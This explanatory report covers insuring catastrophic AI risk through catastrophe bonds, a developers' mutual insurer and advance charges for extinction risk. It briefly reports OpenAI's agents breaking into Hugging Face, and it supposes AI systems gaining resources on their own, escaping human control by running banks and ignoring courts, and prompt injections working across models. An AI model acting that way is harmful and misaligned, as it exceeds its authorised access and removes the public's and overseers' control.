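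The trigger is Beazley's own loss from a single cyber event. The safest class of bonds raised $140 million and covers part of Beazley's losses between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. Since that layer is $400 million deep, the bonds carry 35% of it. If an event cost Beazley $1.2 billion:

investors' loss = 35% × ($1.2 billion − $1 billion) = $70 million

PoleStar Re would pay Beazley the $70 million, and investors would get back only the other half of their principal. At $1.4 billion or more, they would lose all of it.

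The modelling firm RMS put the chance of losses reaching $1 billion at 0.98% a year. The expected loss was lower, at 0.82% of principal a year, because some events would use up only part of the layer. Beazley pays a spread of 7%, about 8.5 times the expected loss, a ratio investors call the multiple.

This structure has two advantages over the arrangements described so far. A bond's collateral is already in the account, whereas nuclear reactor owners pay most of their share after an accident, when some might be unable to. Beazley also has its cover until the end of 2028, while reinsurers can drop a risk at the next January renewal.

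### What the AI proposal contains

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds covering a defined set of large disasters, such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages a power grid. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk and could gain from a market in it. Weil is a law professor who studies AI liability. They think that lawsuits may lead developers to buy this cover voluntarily, but that regulators could also require a minimum amount as a condition of a licence.

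Reti and Weil leave the choice of trigger to experiment. A bond could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. Or it could pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which would avoid having to decide which developer was to blame but would make careful developers share the cost of careless ones' failures. For early bonds, they suggest a combination in which a specified technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it.

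They assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year and add four to six times that amount to attract investors:

developers' annual payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the collateral

If five developers paid about $10 million each, the total of $50 million a year would support:

$50 million ÷ 14% ≈ $357 million, up to $50 million ÷ 10% = $500 million

Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years if regulators required cover, more firms took part and investors gained confidence.

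The paper's formula appears to count the expected loss twice. Its multiples come from Artemis, which divides the whole spread by the expected loss, so at a 2% expected loss, a multiple of four to six means a payment of 8% to 12%. Correcting this slightly strengthens the paper's case, since $50 million would then support $417 million to $625 million of coverage.

More seriously, investors may not accept such a low multiple for a new peril. According to AM Best figures in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, two classes of bonds that Beazley issued in 2024 had multiples of 10.5 and 11.3. Its latest deal had multiples of 5.1 to 8.5, and property bonds averaged 2.97 in 2025. If AI bonds had to match the 2024 Beazley multiples, developers would pay 21% to 23% a year, and $50 million would support only about $220 million to $240 million of coverage.

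### One AI bond in numbers

Suppose a developer sponsors a $100 million bond with a 2% annual chance of a disaster that wipes out the whole principal. The developer pays a 12% spread, the middle of the proposed range, and the collateral earns 3.66%, the rate that Artemis (2026) reported for February. If any loss comes at the end of the year, after the coupon:

coupon = $12 million + $3.66 million = $15.66 million

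expected loss = 2% × $100 million = $2 million

expected return = $15.66 million − $2 million = $13.66 million, or 13.66%

The average catastrophe bond in February offered a spread of 5.25% against an expected loss of 2.35%:

expected return = 5.25% + 3.66% − 2.35% = 6.56%

The AI bond would offer twice as much. Over three years investors would have a 94% chance (0.98³) of getting their principal back, and the developer would pay $36 million for $100 million of cover.

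All of this depends on the 2% estimate, which Reti and Weil call highly uncertain and do not derive. If the true chance were 9.1%, the AI bond would return no more than the average catastrophe bond. At 12%, investors would expect to earn only the interest on the collateral. Hurricane modellers can use more than a century of storm records to rule out an error that large, but AI modellers have no comparable record of disasters, so cautious investors would probably demand a price that allowed for the worse odds.

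### A small market beside a large one

Capital markets are enormous, but very little of their money goes into catastrophe bonds. Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* put the market at $67.6 billion in late November 2026, after $22 billion of new bonds that year. (ILS stands for insurance-linked securities, which include catastrophe bonds.) Nearly all of the market covers natural disasters. In the second quarter of 2026, property catastrophe bonds made up more than 99% of new issues, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

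Beazley sponsored the first cyber bond in January 2023. Nearly three years later, at the end of 2025, cyber bonds offered to large institutions under Rule 144A, the usual American route, totaled $1.235 billion, or 2% of the market. The table compares these amounts with the earlier example, in which a failed AI model caused $100 billion of direct damage and $10 billion of insured losses.

| Source of cover | Amount | Share of $10 billion insured loss | Share of $100 billion direct damage |
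|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed AI bonds, at first | $350 million to $500 million | 3.5% to 5% | 0.35% to 0.5% |
| Cyber bonds, end of 2025 | $1.235 billion | 12% | 1.2% |
| Proposed AI bonds, later | $3 billion to $5 billion | 30% to 50% | 3% to 5% |
| All catastrophe bonds, November 2026 | $67.6 billion | More than 100% | 68% |

The last row is only a measure of scale.

Cyber bonds are few even though investors want more of them than sponsors are offering, according to Brittany Baker of CyberCube in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026). Ordinary reinsurance had become cheaper, so nobody had brought a new Rule 144A cyber bond to market in 2026 by September. Beazley returned in November, seeking $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). Only existing sponsors issued cyber bonds in 2025, and S&P,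 cited by Artemis, considered Axis Capital and Swiss Re unlikely to renew theirs.

AI developers, by contrast, have no cheap reinsurance to choose instead. Investors also have a reason to look for new perils, because catastrophe bond spreads fell in October to their lowest level since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*). Investors are willing to cover deliberate harm too, as they did in March when they bought a $134.5 million terrorism bond from Pool Re (Artemis, 2026, *Catastrophe Bond ILS Market Report Q1 2026*).

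But a rich developer may not want the cover. Anthropic could pay a $100 million claim with less than 0.1% of its $131 billion in cash, so spending $12 million a year to insure against it would make little sense. Bonds large enough to matter to Anthropic would be larger than any that investors have bought for cyber risk. Unless the law requires developers to buy cover, the most likely sponsors are insurers already accumulating AI losses in their portfolios.

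### Choosing a trigger

No AI catastrophe bond existed by June 2026, which Leung and colleagues attribute to the lack of an accepted measurable trigger. Possible triggers, such as a provider's outage or its withdrawal of a model, may bear little relation to insurers' losses. The sponsor therefore faces what the industry calls basis risk, the chance that the bond pays too little or nothing after a disaster and the sponsor must cover the shortfall. Leung and colleagues rate that risk high and expect these bonds to be the fifth of their six arrangements to appear, just before a government backstop.

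Most sponsors avoid basis risk by tying the bond to their own losses, as Beazley did. In the second quarter of 2026, such bonds made up 81% of issuance by value, against 15% for bonds based on an industry-wide loss estimate and 3% for those based on a physical measurement. A developer's own losses would mostly be court awards and settlements. Merck's dispute over NotPetya took six and a half years, and investors who expected their money back after three years would not want to wait that long. An industry-wide trigger needs someone to add up the industry's losses. Verisk's PCS unit does this for natural disasters, cyber and terrorism, but does not list AI as a category.

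Bonds with measured triggers pay out faster. The reinsurer Hannover Re's Cumulus Re bond, renewed in 2026, pays after a defined type of cloud outage. A similar bond for outages at an AI provider looks feasible, but it would pay nothing for silent failures such as the misclassified invoices in the earlier example, because the provider's service would have been running normally.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are the best evidence of what happens when a bond's trigger is a poor match for the disaster it covers. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of them, alongside $105 million of similar contracts, to get money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. The conditions for a payout included a minimum number of deaths, spread to more than one country and a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more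 than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing for it because too few people died in a second country.

COVID-19 met the conditions, but the calculation confirming it came only in mid-April 2020, about five weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The scheme then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each. The Bank dropped its plans for a second issue that year.

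Defenders can fairly reply that the contracts worked as written and that strict conditions kept the price down, since a looser trigger would have paid out for more outbreaks and cost more every year. But pandemics are much easier to measure than AI disasters. Health ministries count deaths, and the World Health Organization publishes the totals. A commenter on the AI proposal asked how a trigger would treat money that an AI system controlled through a human's account, or a disaster involving several developers' models. Reti and Weil answer that the market will try several designs and keep the best. Disasters are rare, though, so investors could trade bonds with a defective trigger for years before anyone discovered the defect.

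Under their combined trigger, escrow protects the money while the parties argue, but victims still wait for the court. If the measurable condition never occurs, the bond pays them nothing, even if they later win in court.

### Investors who lose twice

Investors buy catastrophe bonds largely because hurricanes don't depend on the stock market. Rosanes (2026), in *Cat bonds hold firm as yields compress and capital keeps flowing*, reports that the rating agency Morningstar DBRS still sees this as a main part of their appeal. An AI catastrophe bond would mostly lack this advantage. Reti and Weil acknowledge that a disaster large enough to trigger a payout would probably bring down AI companies' shares, so investors would lose money on the bond while their other holdings were falling.

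They reply that investors could collect the interest on AI bonds and bet against technology shares at the same time. Take an investor with $10 million of AI bonds who expects technology shares to fall 30% in a disaster. To offset the loss of the bonds, the investor would sell borrowed shares worth:

$10 million ÷ 30% ≈ $33 million

If those shares rose by 10% in a year without a disaster, the bet would lose $3.3 million, almost three times the $1.2 million spread on the bonds. Options would limit that loss, but the investor would pay for them every year. The hedge would be cheaper for a fund that already owned more technology shares than it wanted and could sell some. Either way, hedging only transfers the risk of a fall in share prices to whoever takes the other side of the trade.

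Specialist catastrophe funds may find AI bonds hard to hold because their clients gave them money for risks unrelated to financial markets. Luca Albertini of the fund manager Leadenhall argued in September that putting such capital into cyber, AI and data-centre risks requires the right fund structures (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*). Hedge funds have more freedom but usually want higher returns.

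Reti and Weil add that even a failed sale would be useful, because it would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. But it would be hard to tell from the price alone whether this was why investors refused, since they might also distrust the trigger, dislike the link with shares or be unfamiliar with such bonds. Multiples on cyber bonds have fallen since 2024, and AM Best thinks this may be partly because sponsors explained their portfolios better.

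### Would the bonds make developers safer?

Reti and Weil consider prevention at least as important as compensation. They want an independent Catastrophic Risk Index to score each developer's safety practices, much as credit ratings score borrowers. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rose as its score worsened. It would also have to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits. They suggest that evaluations by organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute could feed into the index.

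The price signal would be weak at the suggested size. If the safest developer paid 10% and the least safe 14%, the difference on a $100 million bond would be $4 million a year. Even if the market reached $5 billion and five developers shared it equally, the difference would be only $40 million a year, and these companies spend billions on computing power. Audits and published scores might influence developers more, since customers and regulators would see the results. But credit ratings are a mixed precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies paid by the issuers gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

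Who sponsors the bond also affects the incentive to take care. Leung and colleagues rate moral hazard as low for catastrophe bonds, but they are considering bonds sponsored by insurers, which don't control how a model behaves. If a developer, which does have that control, sponsored the bond, it would have slightly less to lose from causing a disaster because investors would pay for part of it. Requiring the developer to pay the first layer of losses itself would help preserve its incentive to take care.

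### How much capacity the bonds could add

The starting figure of $350 million to $500 million is plausible if sponsors and investors can agree on a trigger. It is about the size of one or two ordinary catastrophe bonds, which averaged $236 million in the second quarter of 2026. If AI bonds grew as fast as cyber bonds did, they would reach about $1 billion three years after the first deal. That may be optimistic, because cyber bonds could draw on an established insurance market and models.

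The proposed $3 billion to $5 billion in AI catastrophe bonds is 2.4 to 4 times what investors had put into cyber bonds by the end of 2025. Creating enough demand would probably take a legal requirement, and investors would still have to agree to supply the money. Some sponsors would also use the bonds to replace reinsurance they could have bought anyway, so not all of the money would add to total insurance capacity.

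The Swiss Re Institute is more pessimistic about systemic risks in general and considers extreme cyber accumulation to be beyond private capacity by definition, according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*. Capital markets do have enough money to absorb a $100 billion loss, so that view goes too far on the amount available. Investors lose more than that on an ordinary bad day for shares, but they accept those losses in return for a stake in companies' profits. Few have yet agreed to risk their whole principal on a software failure, even when paid several times the expected loss. One AI disaster would use up the collateral, and a sponsor would then have to persuade investors to put up more.

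## A mutual insurer owned by AI developers

A mutual insurer belongs to the firms it insures, so frontier developers could set one up without first persuading bond investors to take on AI risk. If five large developers each paid in $1 billion a year for five years, the mutual would hold about $25 billion, enough to cover a quarter of a $100 billion loss. The same companies would have to provide most of the rest just after the disaster. Supporters also expect a mutual to make disasters less likely, which would help even if it could not cover the losses.

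### The proposal

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), published on the legal website Lawfare, Rajiv Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. All three work for AIUC, which insures AI risks and could gain if developers had to buy cover. They argue that nobody is responsible for managing frontier AI's risks. Courts are slow and poorly equipped to do it, and most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without experts investigating what went wrong. Because developers' own money would be at stake, they expect a mutual to enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research.

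A recent incident supports the case for peer review. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes the investigation that followed as voluntary and limited. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent external investigation. A mutual's policies could require one, and a member that refused would risk losing its cover.

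A developer that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the results. Members of a mutual would have a reason to share that cost, because they would all save money when the research prevented a claim.

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests a law that would push developers into a mutual. Only the few companies at the frontier would have to insure, and only against named catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need a limit of about $2 billion or more from an insurer with a high credit rating, and could not use its own captive insurer. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the supply to fail much above $500 million.

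Developers would then have to fill the gap themselves. If they didn't, the government could require insurers to form a joint underwriting association, a pool that covers a risk the ordinary market refuses. Trout calls this the stick because developers would pay more than they would in a mutual, which returns its surplus to members.

Liability law could also lead developers to form a mutual. An article in Lawfare proposes holding frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them causes but cannot pay for, much as state guaranty associations make insurers pay for a failed competitor. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that firms exposed to each other's accidents might then set up a mutual voluntarily, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

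Developers have shown some interest in cooperating. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. A mutual insurer would be a much larger commitment, because each developer would have to agree to help pay for a rival's disaster.

### What nuclear operators and shipowners can pay

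Trout and colleagues take Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) as a model. NEIL insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, and AM Best, which rates NEIL, reports that the insurer aims to be able to pay two full-limit losses. Constellation Energy, a large reactor owner, gives its NEIL limit as $1.5 billion per site in its annual report, *Form 10-K*. Some owners have bought more; Clark, a finance manager, listed NEIL policies worth $2.75 billion in a 2014 letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

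two full-limit losses = 2 × $1.5 billion to 2 × $2.75 billion = $3 billion to $5.5 billion

NEIL can also call on its members for up to ten times their annual premium. Constellation could owe at most about $297 million a year. It carries 22% of reactor owners' retrospective payments under the nuclear liability scheme, and if its share of NEIL is similar, a full call would raise:

$297 million ÷ 22% ≈ $1.35 billion

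NEIL has not made such a call since it was formed in 1973. It usually sends money back to its members, including an estimated $114 million to Constellation for 2025. It also buys reinsurance, some of it from a pool run by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which provides reactors' liability cover.

Even so, NEIL limits its exposure to linked losses. If terrorists damaged several plants within twelve months, it would pay at most $3.2 billion in total, plus whatever it recovered from reinsurers and others. It covers damage to the owners' own plants, whereas an AI disaster would mostly harm other people.

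Shipowners' mutuals are a closer match because they pay for harm to others, such as oil spills and wrecked bridges. These mutuals, called protection and indemnity clubs, cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) describes how the clubs share large claims in layers.

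| Part of one claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs together |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mainly outside reinsurers, with a small part kept by the clubs' captive, Hydra |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate "overspill" contract |

On a $2 billion claim, the clubs would pay $100 million and reinsurance would cover $1.9 billion, or 95%. The clubs' high limits therefore depend mostly on outside capital. When the container ship Dali destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, the loss reached the higher reinsurance layers, according to Reinsurance News. Reinsurers still agreed to add $250 million of cover for 2026/27.

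Reinsurers are more cautious about malicious cyberattacks and pandemics, which resemble AI disasters. For most risks, they will pay any number of large claims in a year. The UK P&I Club (2025) reports that for cyberattacks and pandemics, they pay at most $1.6 billion a year each towards the parts of claims above $750 million. The clubs have to share any shortfall.

An AI mutual would probably face tighter reinsurance terms than shipowners' mutuals do. Trout and colleagues want it to work with reinsurers, as the nuclear mutual NEIL does, but don't expect reinsurers to supply most of the capacity. The developers would have to provide a much larger share of the money than shipowners do.

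### The fund after five years

Suppose that five developers join, each has revenue of $50 billion a year, and each contributes 2% of it. The revenue is an assumed round figure, since the leading companies differ widely in size. Leaving out claims, interest and growth:

annual contributions = 5 × 2% × $50 billion = $5 billion

fund after five years = 5 × $5 billion = $25 billion

Mutuals have collected premiums on roughly this scale. The *2025 Annual Review* of AEGIS, a mutual for electricity and gas companies, shows that it collected nearly $3 billion in premiums in 2025 and passed 36% of that to reinsurers. But AEGIS insures many companies, while each of the five developers here would pay $1 billion a year. At the prices Trout mentions, a $2 billion limit would cost each developer only $120 million to $200 million a year, and the fund would reach $3 billion to $5 billion. A mutual with those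 limits would owe at most $2 billion for a disaster caused by one member, or 2% of a $100 billion loss, so the larger fund would help victims only if the limits rose too.

If the mutual had NEIL's right to call for ten times the annual premium, each developer could owe another $10 billion. The table assumes policy limits high enough for the mutual to pay out everything it has.

| After a $100 billion loss in year five | Fund | Calls collected | Share of loss paid |
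|---|---|---|---|
| All five developers pay | $25 billion | $50 billion | 75% |
| The developer at fault cannot pay | $25 billion | $40 billion | 65% |
| Only two developers pay | $25 billion | $20 billion | 45% |
| Nobody pays | $25 billion | Nothing | 25% |

Even the amount in the bottom row is more than 80 times the cover OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. Reinsurance might add a few billion dollars, since the market might commit $5 billion to $7 billion to a new peril.

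These results could change heavily with timing and growth. If the disaster came at the end of the first year, the fund would hold $5 billion. If revenue instead grew by 50% a year, contributions over five years would total about $66 billion, but more firms would also rely on the models, so the largest possible loss would probably grow too.

### When all the members are in trouble

The calls are the least dependable part of the mutual's funding, because a pool of five companies spreads very little risk. If one developer causes a $20 billion loss, each of the five pays $4 billion. But if a weakness common to all their models causes $20 billion of losses at each company, the total is $100 billion and each developer's share is $20 billion, the same as it would have owed alone.

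Such weaknesses are plausible because the leading developers use similar methods. The same prompt injection can work on several companies' models, and a court ruling against a common way of collecting training data would affect them all. Shipping clubs have much less of this problem, because a collision off Singapore doesn't damage a tanker in Rotterdam.

Someone might reply that a developer valued at $1 trillion could pay a $100 billion loss by selling a tenth of itself. But a valuation is only what investors currently think the shares are worth. If the company sells new shares and gives all the money to victims, the sale doesn't make the company more valuable, so the buyers need a stake of:

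stake = money raised ÷ value of the company

A member valued at $1 trillion could raise $100 billion by selling a 10% stake. If the disaster has cut its value by 90%, to $100 billion, it would have to give the buyers the whole company. The existing shareholders would be left with nothing and would probably prefer bankruptcy. A $1 trillion valuation can therefore provide far less than $1 trillion of cover, and it provides least after an AI disaster, when other members would be trying to sell shares in the same week.

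A $10 billion call would be easier to meet. After the same 90% fall, raising the money would require selling a 10% stake, if buyers could be found. Anthropic could instead pay from its $131 billion in cash, though it has promised to spend far more than that on computing power.

NEIL protects itself by requiring members to hold an investment-grade credit rating or provide security, such as a deposit or a bank's letter of credit. An AI mutual could do the same, and a deposit would be much more reliable than a promise to pay. But five deposits of $10 billion would lock up $50 billion that the developers could otherwise spend on chips and research, which would give them a strong incentive to argue for smaller calls.

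### Would a mutual prevent disasters?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* weighs moral hazard against the pressure insurers put on clients through inspections, conditions and higher premiums for risky clients. Insurance reduces harm only if that pressure is stronger than the moral hazard.

Trout thinks insurers could make the most difference with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers punish a developer for a bad product but have less reason to punish it for endangering strangers. Developers also may be unable to pay for the worst accidents, are racing each other for customers and, in Trout's view, often have overconfident founders. Trout did the research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

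Nearly all the prominent cases of insurers succeeding as private regulators involve mutuals, and even sceptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses. Members know their own technology, so they are harder to fool, and they press careless fellow members to improve. NEIL employs nuclear engineers to work with its members on preventing losses. Ordinary insurers have had influence too. CSIS describes how they grade communities on enforcing model building codes, which gives local governments a reason to adopt the codes.

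But these are mostly selected cases from industries that could learn from repeated accidents. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual, which encouraged Philadelphians to build in brick, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Philadelphia's wooden houses burned often enough to show which precautions worked. A mutual for AI catastrophes might have none to learn from for decades, or might not survive the first one.

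The mutual would also struggle to charge a risky developer more than a careful one. The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raise this objection based on the record of cyber insurance, and Trout accepts it. But he argues that even crude prices, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would discourage it from expanding too fast. An insurer can also refuse cover until a client adopts a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication.

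A mutual that could pay only part of a loss would still gain from preventing it. Assume that a $100 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, that safety measures would halve the chance, and that the mutual could pay $65 billion:

annual saving for the mutual = 0.5% × $65 billion = $325 million

annual saving for everyone = 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million

The mutual would willingly spend up to $325 million a year on those measures, which is most of what they are worth. For a $1 trillion disaster with the same odds, the measures would be worth $5 billion a year to society as a whole but still only $325 million to the mutual. The claim that a mutual reduces risk even where it cannot pay is partly right, because the same precautions often help against both disasters. But the mutual would have little financial reason to buy precautions that help only against the larger one.

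Individual members would have a weaker incentive to prevent losses than the mutual as a whole. In a pool of five equal members, a developer would pay only a fifth of the insured losses it causes. A rich company that could have paid for its own accidents might take less care after joining, unless the other members inspected it closely or made it pay a large deductible on every loss.

### Rivals as inspectors

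Competitors may be reluctant to inspect each other closely. A company that reviews a rival's incident knows that the rival may later review one of its own, so both may prefer to be lenient. Members could also agree to keep standards low because high ones delay everyone's products.

A negligence rule could make this worse. Under such a rule, a developer owes damages only if it was less careful than it should have been, and courts usually judge that by what the rest of the industry does. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry might avoid research that raised the standard, because better practice at one member could make the others look careless. Strict liability would remove this incentive, because meeting the industry's standard would no longer be a defence.

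Members might treat outsiders too harshly. If the law required insurance and only the mutual sold it, its owners could keep a new competitor out by refusing to insure it or by demanding tests that only large companies could afford. Inspections would also give rivals a reason to exchange details of unreleased models, which could help them coordinate prices or launch dates.

Having to pay claims limits a mutual's leniency toward its members. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that a certifier with no money at stake has little reason to be strict, whereas an insurer that approves a dangerous client pays for the mistake. Members of a mutual would also pay for each other's mistakes. But claims might not arise for years, while an early launch brings immediate profit. Paying claims also does nothing to stop members from excluding a newcomer.

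Outside supervision would address both problems more directly. Another Lawfare article proposes governing AI developers as the United States governs stockbrokers, through an industry body whose rules the government can reject or change. Every major developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates their work on risk, but the Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. A mutual would need all three to do what its supporters hope, even if it could pay every claim without public money.

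## Extinction, where no one can be paid

A developers' mutual with $25 billion could pay a quarter of a $100 billion loss, and one with $100 billion could pay all of it. Neither would pay anything if AI killed everyone, so more capital does nothing for existential risk. The schemes proposed for that risk collect money before the event or after smaller accidents, mainly to make developers more careful.

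### Why more capital does not help

Extinction would leave no claimant, court or insurer, and a permanent loss of human control could leave people alive with valid claims that nobody would pay. The collateral behind a catastrophe bond, for example, is safe from the sponsor's bankruptcy, but a bank has to release it and may need a court order to do so. If AI systems ran the banks and ignored the courts, even a fully funded policy could go unpaid.

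An insurer might sell extinction cover very cheaply, because it would collect premiums every year and never receive a claim. It would need almost no extra capital, since capital rules count only what an insurer may have to pay. The price would therefore not indicate how likely extinction is. Prediction markets have the same flaw. People who correctly bet on extinction could never collect their winnings, so even those who expected it would have little reason to bet.

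This is the extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of liability covers a smaller share of the harm as the harm grows:

developer's expected loss = probability × the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets

If a developer has $131 billion, which is what Anthropic has in cash, and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1.3 billion. Liability therefore gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Studies of environmental damage cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found strong evidence of this effect. They also found that compulsory insurance can help, because the premium makes companies pay for expected losses in advance.

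Joint liability among developers helps only with losses that somebody can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes basing each company's share on its own riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power and AI revenue, much as the US deposit insurer charges banks. Five developers together could pay for more of the damage from a cyberattack than one could, but none of them would exist to pay after extinction.

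A public backstop above the private layers fails for the same reason. Trout points out that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too. A government might charge for disaster cover in advance partly to reduce what it would have to spend afterwards, but after extinction it would spend nothing.

### Putting a price on the world

Anyone who wants to charge for the risk in advance needs a probability and a value for what would be lost. One rough sum from online debate takes a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, values the world at 20 years of its output and spreads the bill over 77 annual payments. With output of about $100 trillion a year:

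0.38% × 20 × $100 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $99 billion a year

The 0.38% is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made it in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 predictions against events up to mid-2025 and found that both the superforecasters and the subject specialists had underestimated AI progress.

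That matters because forecasters expect faster progress to bring more danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Those figures cannot simply replace the 0.38%, because they cover any AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, and most of those might leave survivors.

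Other estimates of extinction risk are higher. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate for an extinction-level event was 5%, and a tenth of respondents said 25% or more. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He said current models carried little risk and that his concern was AI systems helping to build ever more capable successors.

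The sum is easy to repeat with these numbers. World output is now about $126 trillion a year, the figure in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), so 20 years of it come to $2,520 trillion. A different approach multiplies 8 billion people by $14.2 million, the value of a statistical life that US regulators use:

8 billion × $14.2 million = $113,600 trillion

The table treats Hubinger's estimate as exactly 10% and assumes that the 2023 survey's 5% covers the years up to 2100. It spreads the cost, without interest, over 74 annual payments to 2100, or over ten for Hubinger's estimate, which covers a decade.

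| Estimate of extinction risk | Annual charge, valuing 20 years of output | Annual charge, valuing lives at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | $129 billion | $5.8 trillion |
| 5% by 2100 (AI experts, 2023) | $1.7 trillion | $77 trillion |
| 10% within ten years (Hubinger, 2026) | $25 trillion | $1,136 trillion |

The highest charge is nearly 9,000 times the lowest. The charge under the last forecast is about 195 times the charge under the first, partly because the probability is 26 times higher and partly because there are fewer years to collect it. Valuing lives instead of output multiplies the charge by another 45.

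Even the lowest charge, which the industry would owe every year, is about as large as Anthropic's whole cash reserve. The highest is nine times the world's economic output, so nobody could pay it.

Both ways of valuing the world have serious faults. Valuing it at twenty years of output counts lives only for what people produce. The American figure comes from what people in a rich country give up to avoid small risks. Applied to everyone at once, it adds up to about 900 years of world output, far more than people could spend on their own safety. Neither method counts future generations, whose loss many people consider the worst part of extinction.

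The choice can decide whether a gamble looks worth taking. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, gives an example in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview. A company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world:

expected gain to the company = 50% × $100 billion = $50 billion

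expected cost, valuing output = $2,520 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $2.5 billion

expected cost, valuing lives = $113,600 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $114 billion

Weil calls this a good bet for the company and a bad one for the world. It is bad for the world if lives are given the value US regulators assume, or if future civilisation is given great weight, as Weil does. If only 20 years of output are counted, the bet is good for the world too.

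### Paying people before the event

The simplest proposal, apocalypse insurance, would have AI developers pay everyone whose life they put at risk. They would pay in advance, since nobody could collect after an extinction. The proposal assumes that people may impose a risk on others only at a price the others would accept. Airlines, for example, could in principle pay each household they fly over a tiny sum for the risk of a crash. A developer's payments would rise with the risk it created, so reckless projects would become too expensive to run.

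The lowest charge in the table, divided equally among 8 billion people, comes to about $16 a year each, and the charge based on Hubinger's estimate and world output comes to about $3,150. People might not accept these sums. The 0.38% forecast implies roughly a 1 in 19,000 chance of death each year, and an American who valued that risk as US regulators do would want about $730 a year to accept it.

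Some people would not accept a large risk of death for any sum, particularly if they were already rich. An extinction risk falls on everybody, so a developer could not exclude the people who refuse. If everyone had to consent, one person could block a project. Without that requirement, the payment would no longer be part of a trade that everyone had agreed to, and a government would have to set the amount.

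Developers might also offer to pay with future wealth. Suppose a company plans to keep 10% of the enormous value it expects from advanced AI and leave 90% to everyone else. It could settle its bill by keeping 9% instead. On paper it would have paid far more than $129 billion, but it would have spent no money and trained its models the same way as before. Requiring cash would prevent this, but it could also stop a project with a small chance of disaster and a very large chance of benefiting everyone, because the benefits had not arrived yet.

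Supporters of apocalypse insurance argue that a company that endangers strangers should bear the cost. The principle is sound, but they tend not to work out how to measure the risk or collect the money. The two legal schemes that follow are attempts to make it workable.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He would collect the money for them through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the harm a victim suffered, and Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an accident shows that something far worse could have happened.

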